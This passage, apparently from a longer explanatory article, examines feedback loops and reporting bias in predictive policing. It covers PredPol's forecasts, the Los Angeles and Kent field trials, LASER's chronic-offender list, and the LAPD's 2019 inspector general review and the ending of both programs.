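Richardson and colleagues use the term "confirmation feedback loop" for a wider cycle than the one in the urn model. Police records overstate crime among the people whom officers target and omit offenses that police overlook. Forecasts based on these records then seem to justify more policing of the same people. A constant police presence in a neighborhood also reinforces stereotypes about its residents, which leads the public to call the police more often about harmless behavior. Officers decide how to respond to each call and whether to record a crime, and those decisions affect the data.

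In New Orleans, a feedback loop arose without predictive software. Officers wrongly targeted transgender residents, in some cases fabricating evidence, and arrested them under an old law against soliciting "crimes against nature." A conviction put a person on the sex offender registry. People convicted under this law eventually made up about 40% of the registry, and 80% of them were Black. Police had to monitor everyone on the registry, so the earlier arrests kept creating more police work.

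Richardson and colleagues illustrate what police records omit by citing estimates that white-collar crime affects 49% of businesses and 25% of households, compared with prevalence rates of 1.06% for violent crime and 7.37% for property crime. These figures come from separate surveys of different populations, so the comparison is rough. The omission of white-collar crime also matters more for how a city divides its police budget than for where it sends patrols, since patrols do little to stop fraud. Unrecorded violence is more relevant to patrols. In New Orleans, the Justice Department found that police had failed to respond adequately to violence against women, and assaults that were never recorded cannot inform a forecast.

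### Can police find and correct the bad records?

Brantingham, the PredPol co-founder, argued that researchers should learn to detect and correct biases in police data instead of rejecting the data. He assumes that biased officers act against the interests of the people they deal with. They may downgrade a victim's burglary to vandalism or discourage the victim from reporting it, and they may upgrade a suspect's trespassing to burglary. Downgrading lowers the estimated risk and leads to under-policing, while upgrading raises it and leads to over-policing. Which effect is larger depends on how police usually learn of the crime. In burglary cases, officers' first contact is mostly with victims, so this reasoning predicts too few patrols in neighborhoods that officers are biased against.

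To study how bias affects PredPol's method, Brantingham generated artificial crime sequences from the aftershock formula, so he knew the true values of μ, θ and ω. He then estimated those values from the data, as the software does, in experiments that varied the kind and amount of bias.

A square with μ = 0.10 and θ = 0.3 averages 0.10/(1 − 0.3) = 0.143 crimes a day. If officers downgrade one in five of these crimes at random, the recorded average falls to 0.114, and a square with 0.12 accurately recorded crimes a day moves ahead of it in the ranking. If officers also upgrade the same number of lesser incidents, the total is correct again, but the individual records are still wrong.

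Richardson and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate the bad records, mainly because a police department, unlike a researcher running a simulation, does not know which records are wrong. Departments have little incentive to identify their own misconduct for a vendor, and no method detects it as it happens, so new data may be tainted too. Several kinds of manipulation can affect the same records, and no vendor can adjust for crimes that were never recorded. The filter from the urn model would not help either, because it relies on officers' records being true.

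This is a good argument against claims that a dataset has been fully cleaned, but it does not show that partial corrections are useless. One such correction happens automatically when a system uses only recent records. The background rate in PredPol's Los Angeles trials covered only the past year, so records from a period of misconduct would have dropped out within a year of the misconduct ending. But the skew can outlast the records if they lead police to keep patrolling the same places, as in the urn model. For systems that rely mainly on victims' reports, continuing misconduct is probably a bigger problem than old misconduct.

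### When the data come from victims

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that the company's data came from "the victims themselves." If that were entirely true, false arrests and planted evidence would matter much less, but the data would still omit crimes that victims did not report. According to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020.

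Low crime reporting can affect how a program ranks places only if reporting rates differ between them. Semsar and colleagues assumed equal rates in their Baltimore simulation. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested the effect of unequal rates in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They used Bogotá, Colombia, because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and had published results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. Across those districts, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported it.

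Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with an aftershock model, matching each district's population and victimization rate. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its real reporting rate. Using about four years of data, they trained one model on all crimes and another on reported crimes only. Each model then picked the 50 one-kilometer squares with the highest predicted risk for each of 189 days. They repeated this process 50 times. The simulated police did not discover or prevent any crimes, so there was no feedback loop.

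The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained only on reported crimes gave Usaquén, where 13% of victims report crimes, 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. It gave Kennedy, where 28% report them, 126.1%, an average of 3.3 squares too many. Usaquén's reporting rate is 57% of the district average, but it lost about four fifths of its hot spots because, as in Oakland, choosing only the top-ranked squares exaggerates a skew in the records.

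Akpinar and colleagues also looked at how much true crime a square needed before the model flagged it. With complete data, the minimum was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in districts that regularly had hot spots. (The numbers are low because the simulation used a fortieth of the population.) With reported crimes only, it varied widely:

| District | Residents victimized in half a year | Victims who reported | Minimum true crime rate for a hot spot |
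|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crimes had similar problems, so the aftershock formula is not the cause.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often still picked the wrong squares. The correction raises every square in a district by the same factor, so it cannot show where the unreported crimes occurred. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and no city could survey enough people to estimate those rates. Surveys also usually record where victims live rather than where the crime took place.

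Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, tried to identify areas with possible reporting disparities using only crime records. They used 1.86 million records from Mexico City to compare each of 1,058 areas with others that had similar patterns of crime. The five most unusual areas had only 44% to 80% of the recorded incidents expected from similar areas. But the method cannot distinguish underreporting from a real difference in crime, and areas that share the same reporting problem may look normal when compared with each other. A city could use the method to choose where to conduct a survey, but not as a substitute for the survey.

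Uneven crime reporting disadvantages different groups in different places. In Bogotá, reporting rates are low both in Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, and Akpinar and colleagues found no simple link with wealth. In the United States, White victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. These differences would tilt forecasts toward poorer neighborhoods, but the distortion would be much smaller than in Bogotá, where the highest district reporting rate is two and a half times the lowest. National averages may hide larger gaps between neighborhoods. Neighborhood poverty does not reliably predict reporting either. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reports that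 one analysis of the US victimization survey found that neighborhood poverty reduced reporting only among men.

### PredPol's actual forecasts

The Markup, working with the technology site Gizmodo, provided the first independent look at PredPol's predictions for police in many cities. Its reporters analyzed 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. They matched these with census data on block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

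In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a higher share of households earning $45,000 or less. The least-targeted block groups were disproportionately White in 28. In 20 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in block groups with fewer forecasts than the median, while most Black residents did in only four.

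The disparities are clearest at the extremes. Across all block groups, the typical correlation between the number of forecasts and the share of Black residents was only 0.16, and for low-income households 0.27. About ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for shopping center parking lots in affluent White areas. Comparing block groups can also hide disparities, because they are much larger than PredPol's squares. In 36 of 46 mostly White block groups whose population had changed little since 2010, the forecasts focused on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents.

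MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete," although the company accepted that the reports appeared to be its own. He named two errors. He said Jacksonville, Texas, had received extra forecasts because it set up too many shifts, but The Markup kept these because police had actually received them. He also said some forecasts dated from after a department had stopped using the software, but the reporters had already removed those. MacDonald attributed the higher number of forecasts in some neighborhoods to residents reporting more crime. That may well be true, but it would mean the forecasts reflect how often residents report crime, which is the problem Akpinar and colleagues describe.

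PredPol's founders already knew such disparities were possible. In a 2018 study, they calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. MacDonald said the company did not send the study to its customers or adopt the more even version the founders had tested, because that version would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

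His argument would have merit if recorded crime matched true crime. The Markup could not check whether it did, and it did not test whether the predicted crimes occurred. The disparities could come from real differences in crime, from differences in reporting, or from records that officers generated themselves. At Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. The deputy police chief said that the algorithm's data included incidents that led to arrests at the complex, as well as 911 calls. He also said that officers spent time there because of other police programs, not the forecasts. Patrols can therefore affect the data even when officers do not act on the forecasts.

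A feedback loop requires forecasts to affect patrols, but The Markup's data cannot show whether they did. Nearly every department refused to release records of how officers responded to the forecasts. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, provided more than a few days of records. Those records showed officers responding to less than 2% of the forecasts, but they may be incomplete.

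## Los Angeles: field trials, the 2019 audit and the end of two programs

For most of the cities in The Markup's data, nobody knows what officers did with PredPol's forecasts. But in Los Angeles, researchers tested the software in randomized trials, and a civilian watchdog later examined how police used it.

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began two programs in 2011, PredPol and LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). PredPol forecast where crimes would occur, and by 2019 the department used it only for car theft and for break-ins and thefts from vehicles. LASER targeted gun and gang violence and used no forecasting model. Crime analysts drew zones around clusters of past gun crime, and commanders kept each zone for at least nine months. Analysts also compiled lists of "chronic offenders." In its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing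 Strategies* (2019), the police commission's Office of the Inspector General found that PredPol was available throughout the city and that LASER had spread to 16 of the 21 police areas.

### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Mohler and colleagues ran their field trials in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately marked 20 squares per shift as likely sites of burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds.

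Patrols can prevent the crimes a forecast predicts, so the fairest test of accuracy uses forecasts that no officer has seen. In two districts of Kent, England, the researchers sent no forecasts to officers at all. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they scored each method on the days when officers had the other map. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the marked squares:

| Place | Software | Analyst |
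|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, using squares that covered 0.1% of the Kent districts and 1.3% of Southwest. But more than 90% of crimes happened outside those squares.

The trials are better known for another figure, a 7.4% reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues derived it from how daily crime varied with the number of minutes officers spent in the squares, not from comparing software days with analyst days. On software days, every additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of 58. On analyst days, the decline was about half as steep and not statistically significant.

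The random draw decided whether officers got the software's map or the analysts' map each day, but not how long they spent in the marked squares. They went there when they were free between calls, so they probably had less time to go on days with a lot of crime. That alone could produce the pattern, even if the patrols prevented nothing. Comparing software days directly with analyst days avoids this problem and gives a much smaller difference. The three divisions had 1,938 of the targeted crimes on software days, 1% fewer than the roughly 1,958 expected at the analyst days' crime rates, a difference that could easily be chance. Officers patrolled marked squares on both kinds of day, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether patrols work. But it gives no clear sign that patrolling the software's squares prevented more crime than patrolling the analysts'.

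The software kept choosing the same places. In Southwest, 97% of its squares reappeared the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's, so any feedback would have had much longer to build up in the software's squares. Runaway feedback also requires patrols to raise the crime count, but the squares contained 3.9% of crimes when officers patrolled them and 4.7% when they did not. The difference is only about eight crimes, so it is weak evidence either way.

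The paper discloses that Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol and that three of the other authors sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police departments in the trials. Random assignment left the authors little room to influence the accuracy results. They had more freedom in choosing how to estimate the effect on crime, which is the weaker part of the study.

### Arrests on software days and analyst days

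In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) re-examined the Los Angeles trials to see whom officers had arrested. They also acknowledged that the earlier estimates were too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did.

Across the three divisions as a whole, the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days, and the total number of arrests was about the same. Inside the marked squares, arrests roughly doubled on software days. The table counts arrests of Black, Latino and White people in the squares, with North Hollywood's software days scaled up to match its larger number of analyst days:

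| Division | Arrests, analyst days | Arrests, software days | Black share, analyst days | Black share, software days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

The Black share of arrests rose in two divisions, but there were so few arrests that the differences could be due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the software picking squares with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on software days in Foothill. This calculation may be unreliable, because it uses 1,937 crimes in Southwest's software squares, where Mohler and colleagues had counted 38 of the targeted crimes. Including every type of crime cannot explain such a gap, since the targeted types made up 55% of reported crime. The two papers may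 have counted crimes over different periods.

Even exactly equal arrest shares would show only that any bias was about the same under both methods, not that either method was unbiased. The software and the analysts worked from the same crime records, and the same officers made the arrests. If Black residents committed half the offenses in a division but made up 70% of arrests whichever map officers carried, the comparison would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. Also, only about 6% of arrests on software days took place in the squares, so even a large shift there would barely change the division totals.

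The design is even less suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Whatever officers recorded on a software day was available to both the software and the analyst the next day, so a loop could have shifted both maps without creating a difference between them. The trials lasted only five to eight months in each division, while the model used a year of records, so for most of each trial, most of the data behind each forecast came from before the trial began.

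Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts based on reported burglaries and vehicle crimes. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department bases its forecasts on arrests or offenses that depend on officers' discretion.

### How patrols changed the records in another city

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring feedback directly. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, with a different racial makeup from Los Angeles. In November 2019, police there added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in their daytime PredPol forecasts. Officers then received the new squares, but the software kept calculating squares by the old rule in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares chosen by the same rule when officers were told to patrol them and when they were not, adjusting for each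 square's past crime.

Serious property and violent crime was about 30% lower in squares that officers were told to patrol, and it did not appear to move to neighboring squares. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about 62%. A second method, which compared squares just above and just below the cutoff for selection, gave a reduction of 64%.

Calls about shots fired more than doubled from their usual level in these squares, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or residents were more willing to report them with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, although the evidence was weaker.

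This suggests that the direction of feedback depends on which records a department uses. Shots-fired calls were among the inputs to the forecasts, so patrols would have raised a square's ranking by increasing those calls and lowered it by preventing serious crimes. For every 1,000 shifts in a square, there were about 0.6 more calls and 2.9 fewer serious crimes, so on balance patrols would have lowered its ranking, the reverse of runaway feedback. Traffic incidents were not an input, but a department that added them could have created a runaway loop.

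In and around the patrolled squares, arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people but not among Black people. Traffic arrests in the squares also disproportionately involved Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so these are the effects of telling officers to patrol a square, not of the time they spent there. The results still show how a forecast could worsen racial disparities in arrests without a feedback loop.

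### LASER's list of chronic offenders

LASER's list also had a possible feedback loop. Analysts in each police area read arrest reports and the cards officers filled out after street interviews, looking for people connected with violence or guns. Under the original rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest, and a violent crime on their record. Every "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. From 2017, each recent violent crime arrest or gun incident counted for five points. The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list, and analysts could give officers a bulletin showing each person's photograph, address and vehicles.

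Jamie Garcia, a volunteer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, described the loop in CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*. Officers look for the people on the list, each stop produces a card, and each card adds a point that helps keep the person there. Garcia said every card counted. LAPD staff told the inspector general that only cards about incidents involving a gun counted, but none of the program's documents defined a "quality contact." Several people had between 20 and 45 points from contacts alone, as many as they would have received for four to nine arrests for violent crimes.

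The scoring rule therefore made a loop possible, as Chicago's use of arrests did. The LAPD's database did not record when anyone joined or left the list, so it is unknown whether being listed raised people's scores. Many people on the list seem to have had little contact with police. When officers tried to find them for parole or probation checks, they failed about 70% of the time.

### The inspector general's review

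The police commission ordered a review of both programs in August 2018 at the coalition's request, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The Office of the Inspector General published the review in March 2019.

Its staff visited eight police areas and found that the criteria for listing chronic offenders varied widely. Five areas accepted informal suggestions from officers, two did not use the points, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Two areas did nothing further with the people they listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list daily. One area used its bulletins to tell officers to stop the person shown, although the standard wording included a warning that being listed was not legal grounds for a stop.

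The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had no points. Only 255 had a detailed breakdown of their score. Of these, 44% had at most one violent crime arrest, and about half had no gun arrest. Among the 233 people on the active list, 53% were Latino, 31% were Black and 15% were White. According to the review, this is close to the makeup of people the LAPD arrested for violent crimes from 2012 to 2018, who were 49% Latino, 34% Black and 12% White. As with the trials, the match does not show that selection was fair, because the same department made the arrests used as the benchmark.

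Poor records also made it hard to judge the LASER zones. More than half of the police hours logged there in 2018 came from parked, unstaffed cars. Three areas had drawn zones around police facilities, and cars parked at these may have accounted for a third of all hours. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones from 2017 to 2018, compared with 4% in the rest of the same areas. Justice & Security Strategies, which had helped design LASER, had earlier credited the program with a 56% drop in homicides in the Newton area, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That evaluation covered a single area over a short period.

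The review found that PredPol's effect on crime could not be measured, though it is sometimes cited as showing that there was none. The LAPD used two systems to track the time officers spent in PredPol squares, and their figures differed widely. For the Devonshire area, the first recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the second 901. For Harbor, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. The inspector general's staff therefore gave up on a more detailed analysis.

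Location data show that officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 squares in January 2019. 74% of these visits lasted less than a minute, probably because many officers were just driving through. The average visit lasted about three minutes, whereas officers in the trials had logged an average of 20 minutes per stop. Even if the 7.4% reduction was real, it might not have carried over to routine use.

Such short visits also gave officers little chance to discover crimes. By then PredPol was forecasting only vehicle crimes, which owners usually report themselves. Both facts suggest that any feedback from crimes that officers discovered was weak in most squares, although some squares got long or frequent visits. The two squares where officers spent the most time both contained police facilities.

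### How the two programs ended

The LAPD suspended the offender list and its database in August 2018, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). When the police commission met on April 9 to discuss the review, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not suspend its place-based tools until it had evaluated them. Chief Michel Moore replied that dropping PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. UCLA graduate students asked the commission to disregard the research supporting PredPol because of Brantingham's ties to the company.

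The LAPD ended the rest of LASER the next day. Its spokesman said that the data were "inconsistent" and that the department wanted to reassess them.

PredPol lasted another year. In a memo dated April 15, 2020, Moore ended its use immediately, citing the city's financial crisis, the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts, BuzzFeed News reported. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejected this explanation and said organizing had forced the decision.

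The budget explanation is plausible. In early 2019 the LAPD was getting PredPol free, but by April 2020 Moore was citing projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars," according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The department apparently had to start paying. Moore had defended PredPol after the review came out, which suggests that criticism alone had not changed his mind. But the coalition had prompted that review, sued for records and organized a letter from 450 academics against the software's approach, which probably made PredPol easier to cut when money ran short.

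The LAPD said it ended LASER because of inconsistent data and PredPol because of cost. Neither decision was based on a measured feedback loop, and the inspector general did not test for one.

### After PredPol

The LAPD announced a replacement for PredPol the same month it dropped the software, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*. In the department's guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department*, Hackman, Medina and colleagues (2021) list the replacement's goals as building trust, reducing crime and helping victims. Commanders answer for public opinion as well as crime figures. Hackman, Medina and colleagues concede that strategies focused only on suppressing crime often leave neighborhoods feeling over-policed.

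In 2021 the coalition published a critical study based on newly released police documents. Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* covered the study and concluded that the department's replacement plans largely shared the flaws of LASER and PredPol. The coalition had campaigned against both programs, so it was not neutral. But the guide supports part of the criticism, because it keeps "location-based enforcement" and still uses crime data to decide where to concentrate police. Analysts who send patrols to places with many records can create the same loop as software.

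Place-based prediction continued after the end of PredPol, the product that made it controversial. PredPol's engineers and customers began moving to SoundThinking in 2023. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the overall evidence mixed and the approach promising if departments confirm that their tools work and add safeguards. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places.
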